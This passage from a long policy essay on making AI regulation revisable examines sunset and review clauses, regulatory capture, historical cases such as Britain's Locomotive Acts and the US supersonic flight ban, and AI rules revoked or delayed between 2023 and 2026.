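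| Feature | Laws that have it, out of eight |
|---|---|
| A duty to collect some data on the law's effects | About six |
| Concrete indicators for judging the law | Two |
| Reports in a form that computers can process | Two |
| Real-time monitoring | One |
| A way for anyone but the Commission to start a revision | None |

Scheduled reviews are common, usually every three to five years, but little follows from them automatically. Six of the laws contain phrases such as "where appropriate" that make review optional. The Cyber Resilience Act, on the security of digital products, will not have its first review until 2030.

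The Commission's monopoly comes more from the EU treaties than from how these laws were drafted, because the treaties reserve almost all legislative proposals to the Commission. Schrepel would let national authorities, technical bodies and civil society groups trigger a review when some measure of harm crosses a preset threshold. The treaties would probably allow that, as long as the Commission still drafted any amendment.

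The audit covers what the laws provide on paper, not whether laws with more of these features adapt better in practice. The AI Act scores relatively well, but its largest revision so far, which delayed some of its main duties in 2026, went through the ordinary legislative process.

Delegated powers are also better suited to changing numbers and lists than basic categories. The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, sorted AI systems by intended purpose. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, could serve almost any purpose, so legislators added a separate chapter on general-purpose models. They could do this fairly easily because the Act had not yet passed. If it had been in force, the Commission could not have made the change under its delegated powers, which do not cover the Act's central definitions.

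Schrepel wrongly criticizes the EU's AI Act for letting the Commission add high-risk uses to the list in Annex III but not remove them. Paragraph 3 of the Act's *Article 7* allows removal if the systems concerned no longer pose any significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights and deleting them from the list does not lower the overall level of protection.

Removing a use from the list is harder than adding one, however. To add a use, the Commission has to show that the use falls within an area already on the list and is at least as risky as the uses already there. To remove one, the Commission has to show that no significant risk remains. A use with a modest risk and very high compliance costs could therefore stay on the list indefinitely, unless legislators amended the Act.

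The Commission must weigh eleven criteria when it assesses a risk, including the benefits of the system and how easily people can correct or reverse its results. Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. The criteria have no weights, and no finding obliges the Commission to act. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) observe that the major AI frameworks do not specify what information would justify a change. They do not necessarily consider this a defect, because rules that try to anticipate every contingency tend to fail in an unpredictable system.

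The timetable may be a more practical problem. After the 2026 delays, Article 7 applies to the uses in Annex III only from December 2027. The Commission must report on its delegated powers nine months before their five-year term ends in 2029, so it will have had less than a year's experience of changing the list by the time it reports.

### What impermanence costs

All of these mechanisms make it less certain that a rule will last, and some rules work only if people believe they will. Suppose a government promises AI companies that it will never use their failure reports against them in court. Once it has the reports, it may be tempted to prosecute. Companies that foresee this will not report their worst failures, even if the officials making the promise are sincere.

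Economists call this problem time inconsistency. People do not believe a promise if they expect whoever made it to have reason to break it later. In 1977, Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott concluded that a government can do better by committing to a rule than by choosing what looks best at each moment. A confidentiality promise that expires after three years does little to reassure a company whose reports will stay on file after that.

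Companies may also hold back investment because they doubt that legislators will renew a policy in time. A federal tax credit that began in 1992 reduced American wind farms' taxes for each unit of electricity they produced in their first ten years. Congress let the credit lapse for new farms in 1999, 2001 and 2003 before renewing it, and installations fell by more than 70% in the year after each lapse. According to the Department of Energy's market report for 2013, developers installed about 13,100 megawatts in 2012, when the credit was again about to expire, and about 1,100 in 2013, a fall of 92%.

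Congress had renewed the credit in early January 2013. But wind farms take a long time to plan, and many developers had started no new projects because they expected the credit to end.

The permanent loss was smaller than 92%, because developers had rushed to finish projects before the deadline. Installations averaged about 7,100 megawatts a year over 2012 and 2013, slightly more than in 2011. The swing still hurt the industry, and employment fell from about 80,000 to about 50,000 in a year.

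Wind farms that had already qualified kept the credit for their full ten years, and only the offer to new farms was temporary. Without a commitment to existing farms, investors would have had to worry that Congress would stop paying once the turbines were up. This problem, known as time inconsistency, might have prevented many of the farms from being built.

How much an expiry date discourages companies depends on what they have to build. Romano doubts that sunset clauses would do much damage in finance, where products change quickly and few projects take as long to develop as a new drug. Congress had to renew the American derivatives regulator periodically, and innovation in those markets was still rapid. An AI reporting rule resembles the financial case, since a company can comply with a few staff and some software. A rule requiring data centres that can resist foreign spies is closer to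 the wind farm case.

If an AI company could build a testing laboratory for 30, it might save 10 a year on complying with a safety rule. At Listokin's discount rate of 10%, those savings are worth 100 if the rule is permanent but only 17 if it lasts two years. The company would therefore not build the laboratory for a two-year rule unless it saw more than about a 15% chance that legislators would make the rule permanent after that. Companies can invest despite considerable doubt about a rule's future if the return is high enough, but Frazier warns that a vague sunset clause leaves them unsure whether adapting is worthwhile at all.

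### Designing a rule for revision

The evidence for particular design features comes mostly from case histories and officials' opinions, so it is suggestive at best. It is clearest about timing. The gun ban expired before its effects could be measured, while a 12-year review would come far too late for most AI rules. Legislators should base the expiry or review date on when they expect the first useful data, and count from the day enforcement begins, because an unenforced rule produces no evidence. Frazier recommends "sunrise clauses", under which a law takes effect only once the regulator has shown it can enforce the law. California's privacy agency, for example, fell so far behind in writing its rules that a court delayed their enforcement.

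The rule should also specify what reviewers will measure, and companies should start collecting that data at once. Otherwise reviewers may lack good information, as many states did when they reviewed their agencies. Reviewers also need time. Tennessee allotted 6,000 hours to reviewing its mental health department and fewer than 50 to four agricultural boards combined, which is a better use of staff than giving every rule the same cursory look. An AI regulator could concentrate on the provisions most likely to go out of date, such as computing thresholds.

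Skladany, in *Adaptive AI Laws*, would go further and have rules change automatically, for instance by tightening safety requirements when models reach a certain level of ability. Companies would know in advance what to expect. But as with Winter and Bullock's event-triggered rules, legislators have to choose the trigger years ahead, and developers could train their models to stay just below it. A badly chosen trigger would do less harm if it forced a review instead, as Schrepel suggests.

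Where companies must make long-lived investments, legislators can decide on renewal a year or more before the expiry date and let those that have already invested keep their existing terms. Promises people have relied on, such as confidentiality for companies or protection for whistleblowers, should outlast the rule that contained them.

Legislators also have to choose what happens to a rule if they fail to agree. If the main danger is that the rule will impose needless costs, expiry is a reasonable default, provided that opponents cannot block a vote on renewal. If the rule guards against irreversible harm, Breyer's version is safer, because it forces a vote but leaves the rule in place if Congress reaches no decision. A single AI law could use both defaults. For example, the required format for companies' failure reports might expire after three years, while the duty to protect model weights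 from theft would remain until legislators voted to remove it.

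## Histories of lasting mistakes and of industry influence

A mistaken safety rule may last for decades if it stays in force until legislators vote to remove it. Two famous examples are the British law that made someone walk in front of every motor vehicle and the American ban on supersonic passenger flight over land. A lasting mistake is worse than a lost protection only if it does more harm over its extra years than the protection would have prevented. The comparison therefore depends on when each rule became a mistake, as well as how long it lasted.

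### The Locomotive Acts

In the 1830s British engineers ran steam-powered passenger coaches between towns at about 12 miles an hour. A parliamentary committee judged them safe in 1831 and expected them to become cheaper than horses, but high road tolls and competition from railways put them out of business. By the 1860s most steam vehicles on the roads were traction engines, slow machines that weighed many tons and hauled heavy loads. They frightened horses, threw sparks and broke up road surfaces.

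In 1861, Parliament allowed steam road locomotives to travel at 10 miles an hour. The Locomotives Act of 1865 cut the limit to 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns, and required a crew of at least three. One of them had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag and help riders with frightened horses. This was a tolerable burden on traction engines, which went little faster than a person walking. But the Act also covered lighter and faster vehicles, which engineers had already shown to be possible.

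In 1878 Parliament dropped the national requirement for a flag, but someone still had to walk in front of the vehicle, at a reduced distance of 20 yards. Karl Benz patented his petrol car in Germany in 1886, and French companies were selling cars by the early 1890s. In October 1895 magistrates in Farnham fined the engineer John Henry Knight for using a petrol car he had built without the licence that a locomotive needed. In 1896 Parliament exempted vehicles under three tons from these rules and let them travel at up to 14 miles an hour.

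The railways and the owners of horse-drawn coaches, whom popular accounts blame for the restrictions, stood to lose from steam on the roads, but so did people who rode horses and local authorities that paid for repairs. Industry influence is easier to see in the repeal. Sir David Salomons, an enthusiast, organised a campaign for reform in 1895. Harry Lawson, a company promoter who was buying up motor patents hoping for a monopoly, also wanted the law changed.

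Parliament took 31 years to correct the 1865 Act, but did so only ten years after Benz's patent. Nobody can say with confidence how much harm the delay did. Britain began making cars later than France and Germany, but by 1913 it had overtaken Germany and was producing about 34,000 vehicles a year, compared with France's 45,000. The greater loss may have been the better steam vehicles that nobody built between 1865 and 1896, but there is no way to count them.

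British roads also offer an example of a missing protection. Parliament raised the speed limit to 20 miles an hour in 1903, drivers came to ignore it, and in 1930 Parliament abolished speed limits for cars. More than 7,000 people a year were dying on the roads, and in 1935 a limit of 30 miles an hour took effect in towns. Deaths fell from 7,343 in 1934 to 6,502 in 1935, although compulsory driving tests and new pedestrian crossings probably explain part of the fall. If the new limit prevented 300 deaths a year, having it four years earlier would have prevented 1,200. The red flag rule lasted far longer, but it mostly harmed commerce and convenience, so it is not obviously the worse mistake.

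### The ban on supersonic flight over land

An aircraft flying faster than sound makes shock waves that people on the ground hear as a sonic boom. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration arranged for military jets to make more than 1,200 booms over Oklahoma City in six months. By the end, about a quarter of the residents interviewed said they could not learn to live with the booms. In 1973 the agency banned civil supersonic flight over the United States.

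The public had complained about booms since the 1960s tests, when the American government still hoped to build its own supersonic airliner. Some people still suspect that the ban was meant to hurt Concorde, the British and French airliner, because Congress had stopped funding the American rival in 1971. According to the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), researchers in 1973 could not identify an acceptable level of boom. The ban applies to speed, even though the agency said it aimed to protect people from noise, not to prohibit speed as such, and foresaw that aircraft might one day fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground.

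As the FAA foresaw, pilots can now fly faster than sound without a sonic boom reaching the ground. At the right altitude and speed, and in suitable weather, the atmosphere bends the shock waves upwards. NASA measured the effect in a research project, and the company Boom Supersonic demonstrated it in February 2025. The company needed an exemption for its flight, and the FAA grants these only for purposes such as research and testing.

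The FAA had several chances to update its supersonic rules before then. It asked for information on noise standards in 1986, proposed some for take-off and landing in 1990, and withdrew them in 1994 because it wanted more research. In 2018 Congress told it to take the lead on supersonic policy. In 2020 it proposed take-off and landing standards again, then turned to negotiating international ones. The international standard for booms in flight is not due until 2031.

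President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban on supersonic flight over land in June 2025, but the agency had to consult the public first. It took a year to publish its proposal, and comments closed on 17 August 2026. The ban, adopted 53 years earlier, was still in force on 25 August, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Greenberg Traurig's briefing *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* describes a bill on the subject that was then before Congress.

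Under the proposal, an aircraft could exceed the speed of sound if the pressure of its sonic boom stayed below 0.11 pounds per square foot at the surface. Repeal would not bring back supersonic airliners immediately, because the FAA still has to write noise standards for take-off and landing. It has to finish its permanent standards by June 2027, and the planned rule would include periodic reviews to keep up with quieter technology.

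The only savings the FAA quantifies are about $2.4 million in paperwork. That figure leaves out the value of faster journeys and of any aircraft companies would have built if they could have sold them. This value could be large, but it could also be small, since Concorde struggled to make money even on ocean routes where it could fly at full speed. The ban made the value harder to estimate, because companies had little reason to develop quiet aircraft that airlines could not use.

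Both rules restricted a trait that accompanied the harm when they were written. Self-propelled vehicles were heavy and alarming, and supersonic aircraft were loud. Engineers later found ways to avoid the harm, but the restrictions remained. AI rules that use computing power as a sign of danger have the same weakness. The FAA can fix its rule by regulating noise directly, but AI regulators have no instrument that measures danger as well as a microphone measures a sonic boom.

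### Famous failures and invisible successes

These two cases show that a bad restriction can last for decades, but not how often that happens. Few people would have heard of the red flag law if the cars it delayed had turned out to be useless. Most policies that narrowly win referendums survive for a very long time, and historians have had no reason to write about most of them.

Successful restrictions are even easier to overlook, because the harm they prevent never happens. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the American drug regulator, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide until its distributor supplied better evidence of safety. In countries that had allowed it, the drug caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies. Without those countries for comparison, Kelsey's caution would have looked like needless delay. If every country restricted a dangerous kind of AI, there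 would be no such comparison, and the restriction might seem as needless as a red flag law.

The loss of a good rule can be invisible too. If a reporting requirement lapses and no accident follows, nobody learns whether the country was safe without it or just lucky. A fair comparison of lasting mistakes with lost protections would estimate the effect of every restriction that a government adopted in some period, including the forgotten ones, rather than rely on famous cases, however many there are.

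### Stigler's theory of capture

The Locomotive Acts and the supersonic ban could last without an industry's support because ordinary people had real complaints about horses, roads and noise. The economist George Stigler thought such rules were exceptional. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit, as they might buy any other service.

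One of his examples was the U.S. quota on oil imports, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, or roughly $25 per American. The industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash. But a cash subsidy would have attracted new refiners who wanted a share, while the quota protected the existing ones.

The industry thus won even though the public lost twice as much as the industry gained. Few people will study oil policy to save $25 a year, but an oil company with millions at stake can afford lobbyists and campaign contributions. Elections don't correct this imbalance because people vote on many issues at once. A politician who refuses an industry's request may face a well-funded opponent, while most people who benefit from the refusal never hear of it.

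Stigler expected industries to use the state above all to keep out competitors. The board that regulated American airlines had not allowed any new major carriers since it was created in 1938. Stigler also studied state limits on truck weight in the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take business from railways. If railways influenced these limits, states where railways carried goods short distances should have had stricter ones, because trucks competed best on short routes. States with more trucks on farms should have had looser ones, because farmers were powerful too. The data fitted both predictions. Texas and Louisiana limited a truck to 7,000 pounds of cargo if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railway, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one.

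The evidence from occupational licences was weaker. Stigler predicted that states would license an occupation earlier if it had many members and they lived mostly in large cities, where they could organise easily. All nine statistically significant results fitted the theory, but more than half of his results were not significant. He called his data crude and claimed only "a modicum of additional support" from a comparison between occupations.

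An essay in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, criticises George Stigler for drawing a general theory from two brief case studies and very basic statistics. Other critics add that he did not rule out that regulators were serving the public. For example, states with better roads allowed heavier trucks, as they would if they simply wanted to protect their roads.

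Events soon contradicted the theory as well. Congress removed most controls on airline competition in 1978 and on trucking in 1980, although many established companies wanted to keep them. Capture had not made the airline rules permanent, but repealing them had taken 40 years. Some accounts credit economists and congressional staff who publicised how little the public gained from the controls, while others emphasise the inflation of the 1970s, which made politicians eager to lower prices.

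### How AI companies influence policy

Officials who do not understand a technology need advice from people who do, many of whom work for the companies the officials may regulate. Dickinson considers AI especially prone to regulatory capture for this reason and because a few rich companies dominate the industry. So although uncertainty is a reason to make rules revisable, it also helps companies influence the revisions.

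For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts were current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Most were in the United States, with a few in Europe, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed each expert a list of ways in which industries influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. Two researchers then independently classified the answers.

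| Channel of influence | Interviews, out of 17 | Examples the experts gave |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 | Warning that regulation would help China win a race; offering voluntary commitments as a model for law |
| Direct advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and panels |
| Influence on academics | 10 | Paying for research centres; supplying computing power |
| Managing information | 9 | Withholding details of training data; publicising beneficial uses |
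| Status | 7 | Dismissing critics outside industry as out of date |
| Influence on the media | 7 | Buying sponsored articles; co-hosting events |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Supporting candidates who oppose regulation |
| Information overload | 1 | Sending officials more material than they can assess |

The counts measure what experts noticed, not how well each method worked. The sample was small and not random, and it predates most AI regulation. The list may also have prompted some answers.

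Most of the experts did not think American AI policy was already captured. When they described what capture would look like, a majority feared weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation to shut out competitors, and one of them thought this made little sense when training a model could already cost a billion dollars. But a former congressional staff member suggested that large companies might want their existing practices written into law, because they would avoid new expenses while competitors would have to adopt the same practices.

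AI lobbying has since grown quickly. *Generative Influence*, by the advocacy group Public Citizen, counts more than 3,500 federal lobbyists who worked on AI issues in 2025, a quarter of all federal lobbyists. The count includes anyone whose disclosures mentioned AI, autonomous vehicles or data centres, so many may have spent little time on AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* puts payments to Washington lobbyists for AI work at almost $130 million that year, with Microsoft, Meta and Google spending the most.

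Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) set out to classify how companies capture AI regulation in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, which examines 100 news stories about the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits between 2023 and 2025. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* reports that they found 249 cases that fitted patterns of capture, and that attempts to control how people talk about AI were among the most common. This agrees with the interviews, but news stories are better evidence of attempts at influence than of whether those attempts changed policy.

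Public comments on proposed regulations, however, suggest that companies are not overwhelming officials with technical evidence. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, analysed 2,664 comments on 40 proposed AI rules and requests for information from American agencies. Universities, civil society groups, trade associations and government bodies cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as companies did in comments of the same length. Universities cited about eight times as much research as companies. Companies were not unusually likely to cite their own work.

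Tran and colleagues conclude that companies probably do not capture AI policy through public comments alone. The study does not cover private meetings, where companies may do most of their persuading. Trade associations also cited legal sources more than three times as often as companies did, so some companies may leave the detailed arguments to the associations that represent them.

Industries other than AI could also gain from AI regulation. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology firms have seldom lobbied for regulation to keep out competitors, and that lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies could press a regulator to protect them from AI. This would resemble the railways' campaign against trucks. The legal profession would defend a rule that only licensed lawyers may give legal advice, whether the rule protected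 clients from bad software or kept good software from competing with lawyers.

### When easier repeal helps the industry

Stigler's reasoning applies to repeal as well. If a safety rule costs a few companies a lot and protects everyone else a little, the companies have more reason to attack it than the public has to defend it. After the financial crisis, for example, the Dodd-Frank Act required banks to move some of their riskier derivatives trading out of the parts of the bank with government insurance. Citigroup's lobbyists recommended most of the wording of a bill to undo the requirement, and Congress adopted it in 2014 as part of a large spending law. Losing the requirement may not have done much harm, since the head of the Federal Reserve had doubted that it made banks safer. But the same approach would have worked just as well against a better rule.

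Suppose one AI rule prevents harm worth 10 a year but has a 10% chance of repeal each year because companies dislike it. Another rule does harm worth 10 a year by shutting out new companies, but has only a 1% chance of repeal each year because established companies defend it. At a discount rate of 10%, the benefit of the protective rule is worth 10 ÷ (0.1 + 0.1) = 50, and the harm from the captured rule is 10 ÷ (0.1 + 0.01), or about 91. In this example, the captured rule does more harm than the protective rule does good because it tends to last longer.

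However, making repeal easier is a good remedy for capture only if it substantially weakens an industry's ability to defend a rule. If a reform doubled each rule's chance of repeal, the protective rule would lose about 17 of its value, while the harm from the captured rule would fall by only about 8. If the reform instead added ten percentage points to each chance, the protective rule would lose the same 17, but the harm from the captured rule would fall by about 43, easily enough to justify the loss. A compulsory public vote, like the one in Romano's sunset scheme, might weaken an industry's defense enough. Reducing the number of votes needed for repeal might mostly help companies get rid of rules they dislike.

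### The Montreal Protocol

A rule can also be easy to revise without being easy to abandon. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to limit chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. Scientists had reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, but they had not yet settled its cause. The first schedule required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs, the main chemicals, before the end of the century.

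The schedule has changed several times since, in three steps:

1. Panels of experts review the science, the environmental effects and the available technology at least every four years.
2. The member countries can then adjust the schedule for any chemical the treaty already covers. If they cannot all agree, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided that it includes most developing countries and most of the others.
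3. The adjustment binds every member without a new round of ratification.

Adding a new chemical is harder, because an amendment binds only the countries that ratify it. In 1990 the members replaced the 50% cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 moved the deadline for industrial countries to 1996. Developing countries had more time, and a fund helped pay their costs. Scientists now expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040.

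The Montreal Protocol has lasted without much legal entrenchment. A country can leave on one year's notice once it has been bound for four years, but none has. Leaving would be costly because members restrict trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with non-members. Staying became cheaper as companies developed substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had opposed regulation for years, but came to support international limits in 1986 and could expect to profit from selling replacements. A concentrated industry's interests thus helped keep a good rule in place.

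An AI agreement could copy this structure by making it hard to abandon the duty to prove that a system is safe, while letting experts revise the tests. Companies could then invest in safety without fearing that the duty would disappear, and regulators could still correct a bad threshold. Only a few companies make the most advanced AI, just as a few chemical companies made most CFCs. But scientists could check whether the treaty was working by measuring ozone in the atmosphere, whereas experts still disagree about how to measure the danger from an AI system.

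The Montreal Protocol, like the red flag law, is a famous case but not a typical one. Like Montreal, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 combined a lasting commitment, to limit greenhouse gases, with targets that governments would renegotiate. The United States never ratified it, and Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011. Substitutes for fossil fuels were expensive at the time, and Kyoto had no trade restrictions like Montreal's to discourage members from leaving. Countries would have similar reasons to abandon an AI agreement if they believed that unsafe systems were much cheaper or more powerful than safe ones.

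## AI rules revoked, delayed or rewritten, 2023 to 2026

Governments began to undo AI rules soon after adopting them. The main reversals came within little more than two years, whereas only about a fifth of the winning policies in Freitas-Groff's referendum study were gone after a century. These reversals are some evidence that AI policy gains may not last. They should encourage people who want AI rules to be easy to undo only if governments changed the rules because they had learned something.

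Four facts are useful in each case: what changed, how long after adoption, whether anyone had applied the rule by then, and what reason the government gave. These cases are well known because the rules changed, so they can't show how often AI rules in general are repealed. The European Union's bans on the most harmful uses of AI, for example, took effect in February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models in August 2025, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, and both are still in force.

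### The American executive order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development and use of AI, on 30 October 2023. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025.

Agencies had already carried out much of Biden's AI executive order. The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) reported that they had completed every action due in the first year, more than a hundred. Many of these were guidelines, memos and reports, but the government had also used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests. It had proposed a rule to put this reporting on a regular schedule but had not finalized it when Biden left office. In Axios' *AI executive order hits 1-year mark* (2024), Brad Carson, who heads an AI advocacy group, predicted that no new president would want to throw this work away and "start from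 scratch".

Trump revoked the order on his first day, as the 59th of 78 orders and memoranda listed in the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025). The stated reasons concern diversity programmes, immigration, climate policy and inflation, not AI. Republicans had promised the repeal in their July 2024 platform, before the agencies had finished their first year's work, so the results of that work can hardly have influenced the decision.

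Three days later, in *Executive Order 14179* (2025), Trump called earlier AI policies "barriers to American AI innovation", again without an example or an estimate of their cost. He also told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify whatever stood in the way of American dominance in AI. The review would have come before the revocation if evidence had guided the decision.

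The review made the outcome more selective than the revocation. Trump asked for revisions to two memoranda on how federal agencies use and buy AI. The replacements, issued in April 2025, kept the agencies' chief AI officers and required testing for the government's riskiest uses of AI. The AI Safety Institute similarly survived under another name.

Part of the policy on testing companies' models has since returned. In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). Companies can refuse, and Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the government has no power to approve or block a release. The administration finished its testing framework in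 August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

The order targets models that are unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. It came two months after Anthropic had limited access to Claude Mythos, largely because of that ability. New evidence about the technology therefore probably changed the administration's mind, although evidence about Biden's order had not. The most encouraging fact here for defenders of reversible rules is that the administration that revoked a policy later moved part of the way back. But this took more than 16 months, and the new order would have come too late if a model had done irreparable harm in that time.

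### Colorado's AI Act

In May 2024 Colorado became the first American state with a comprehensive AI law, Senate Bill 24-205. It covered businesses that used AI in important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them, lend to them or rent them a home. LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) lists the main duties as taking reasonable care to prevent discrimination by algorithms, running a risk-management programme, assessing each system's impact every year and telling consumers when AI was involved.

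Governor Jared Polis signed the bill with reservations and urged legislators to improve it before it took effect in February 2026. An attempt to amend it failed in May 2025. In a special session that August, legislators again could not agree on a rewrite and only postponed the duties to 30 June 2026.

On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the law in federal court, and the Justice Department intervened in the case. Legislators introduced a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 1 May. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the bill passed on 12 May with one vote against it in the Senate and six in the House, and Polis signed it two days later.

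The new law drops the risk-management programmes and impact assessments, which businesses had criticised, according to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology*. Instead, a business must tell people that it is using automated decision-making technology. If a decision goes against someone, the business must explain the technology's role within 30 days, let them correct wrong data and offer human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". Developers must tell their business customers about a system's uses and limits.

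The replacement is stricter in some respects. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026), which summarises an analysis by the law firm Mintz, points out that the new law covers more kinds of technology. The law can also apply when a person makes the final decision, if the system's ranking or score affected the result, so a business can't avoid it just by having someone approve the software's recommendations.

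Colorado's legislators replaced the old duties before anyone had enforced them. The dates in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) suggest that the old duties still took effect on 30 June 2026, because the act repeals them only from 1 January 2027. But Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that the state's attorney general had said he would not enforce them over the summer. Colorado could therefore have tried its law for six months but chose not to.

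The same governor signed both Colorado laws, and the same senator, Robert Rodriguez, sponsored both, so a change of power in the state does not explain the rewrite. The sponsors said they wanted to protect consumers without placing an onerous burden on businesses. The change of power in Washington did matter, because it put the Justice Department on xAI's side.

The new law will produce only a little evidence about how it is working. Each January from 2028, the attorney general must report how many cases the office has brought and how often it has given businesses 60 days to fix a violation. Both the reporting requirement and the 60-day allowance end on 1 January 2030, so legislators are sure of only two reports. These will count enforcement actions but will not show whether people are getting fairer decisions. The abandoned impact assessments would have provided more evidence of that, since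 businesses would have had to examine their systems for discrimination every year and the attorney general could have asked to see the results. The legislature gave the attorney general $46,190 for the first year's work, assuming it would take less than half of one employee's time.

### The European delay

The EU's AI Act became law in the summer of 2024, but its parts take effect at different times. Its most demanding duties apply to high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications or controls a medical device. Providers of these systems must manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and show that the system is accurate. These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III, and a year later for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

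An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the duties for the uses in Annex III by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for products by 12 months, to 2 August 2028 (Council of the EU, 2026). The law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, less than a week before the first of these duties would have begun.

Officials cited delays in the technical standards for high-risk AI. Companies normally follow such standards to show that they comply with EU product rules, but the European standards bodies had missed their original deadline of April 2025. Many national governments were also late in setting up the authorities that would enforce the rules. Legislators argued that without standards or authorities, compliance would cost more than expected.

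The law contains two other changes that rest on different evidence. Since February 2025, the Act had required companies to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. Legislators softened this to a duty to support the development of that understanding. The European Union said that companies' experience had shown strict obligations to be unsuitable for some of them, and that data indicated an extra burden on smaller firms. Here, at least, a government changed a rule after applying it for about 17 months. But the experience came from the organisations that had to comply, and the text does not identify the data or compare the burden with any benefit from better-trained staff.

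Legislators also banned companies from selling AI systems designed to make sexual images of children, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban, which applies from 2 December 2026, also covers other systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack adequate safeguards. "Nudification" apps had spread since 2024, and the Act already required the Commission to keep its list of bans under review. Amending a law in response to evidence can therefore tighten it as well as loosen it.

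The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo considers the Omnibus a missed opportunity. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and that the EU has only given itself more time. If she is right, the EU has postponed a mistake without correcting it. Supporters of the original duties object instead that the delay leaves people without protection for another 16 months.

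Some of that protection will never take effect, because systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly. One sale exempts every later copy of the same model, so a company that sells its first copy of a recruitment tool in November 2027 can keep selling it under the old conditions as long as it doesn't change the design significantly. Most software changes too often for the exemption to last, and systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Even so, the delay is another policy that legislators can reverse more easily than they can undo its effects.

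The new dates are fixed. The Commission had first proposed that the duties begin a set time after it confirmed the standards were ready, and no later than the present dates. Fixed dates are easier for companies to plan around, but if the standards are late again, legislators will have to pass another amendment or let the duties begin without the standards.

### Learning from a rule that has not started

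Legislators changed Colorado's original duties and the EU's high-risk duties before either had governed any decision. No official had found a violation, and no rejected applicant had used the law to challenge a result. This is the most important fact in these cases for the argument that reversible rules let governments learn. In Listokin's main example, lawmakers drop a policy after seeing it fail. If a country paid 20 to introduce the policy but dropped it before it began, it would end up with 480, less than the 500 from never trying, and still wouldn't know whether the policy worked.

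Legislators can reply that they can also learn about a rule before it applies. A company preparing to comply may find a definition too vague to follow, and officials may find that they cannot write the standards they promised. Correcting such faults early is also cheaper, because companies have not yet hired staff and bought software to meet the wrong requirements.

Colorado's legislators consulted widely. They convened several task forces before passing the new law, according to *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the legislature's own staff (Vivek, 2026). The EU's case is even stronger because anyone could check whether the standards existed. It would have been unfair to fine companies for failing to meet requirements that nobody had yet explained.

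A government that revises a rule before it takes effect will tend to hear more about the harm the rule might do than about the harm it might prevent, even if no company misleads it. Companies can estimate the cost of compliance in advance and have good reason to describe it in detail. The benefits mostly appear later, when an impact assessment uncovers a biased hiring system or a rejected tenant gets a wrong record corrected. The people who would benefit do not yet know it, so they cannot testify.

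A change to a rule also needs evidence that supports that particular change. Missing standards are a good reason to move a date, but they don't show that the duties themselves are too strict or too weak. The EU mostly respected this distinction by postponing the high-risk duties instead of removing them. Colorado went further and removed duties whose effects it had never observed. Its decision rested on a prediction, though possibly a correct one, since impact assessments can become paperwork that nobody reads.

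The Commission was itself responsible for some of the missing guidance, and national governments had chosen how quickly to set up their authorities. If unreadiness counts as a reason for delay, a government that dislikes a rule could prepare for it slowly and then cite the lack of preparation. Whether or not anyone did so in 2026, legislators should make this harder, for example by starting the simplest duties on time or by requiring companies to collect data during a delay.

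### California's second attempt

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September and it never became law. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, be able to shut a model down, and hire independent auditors every year.

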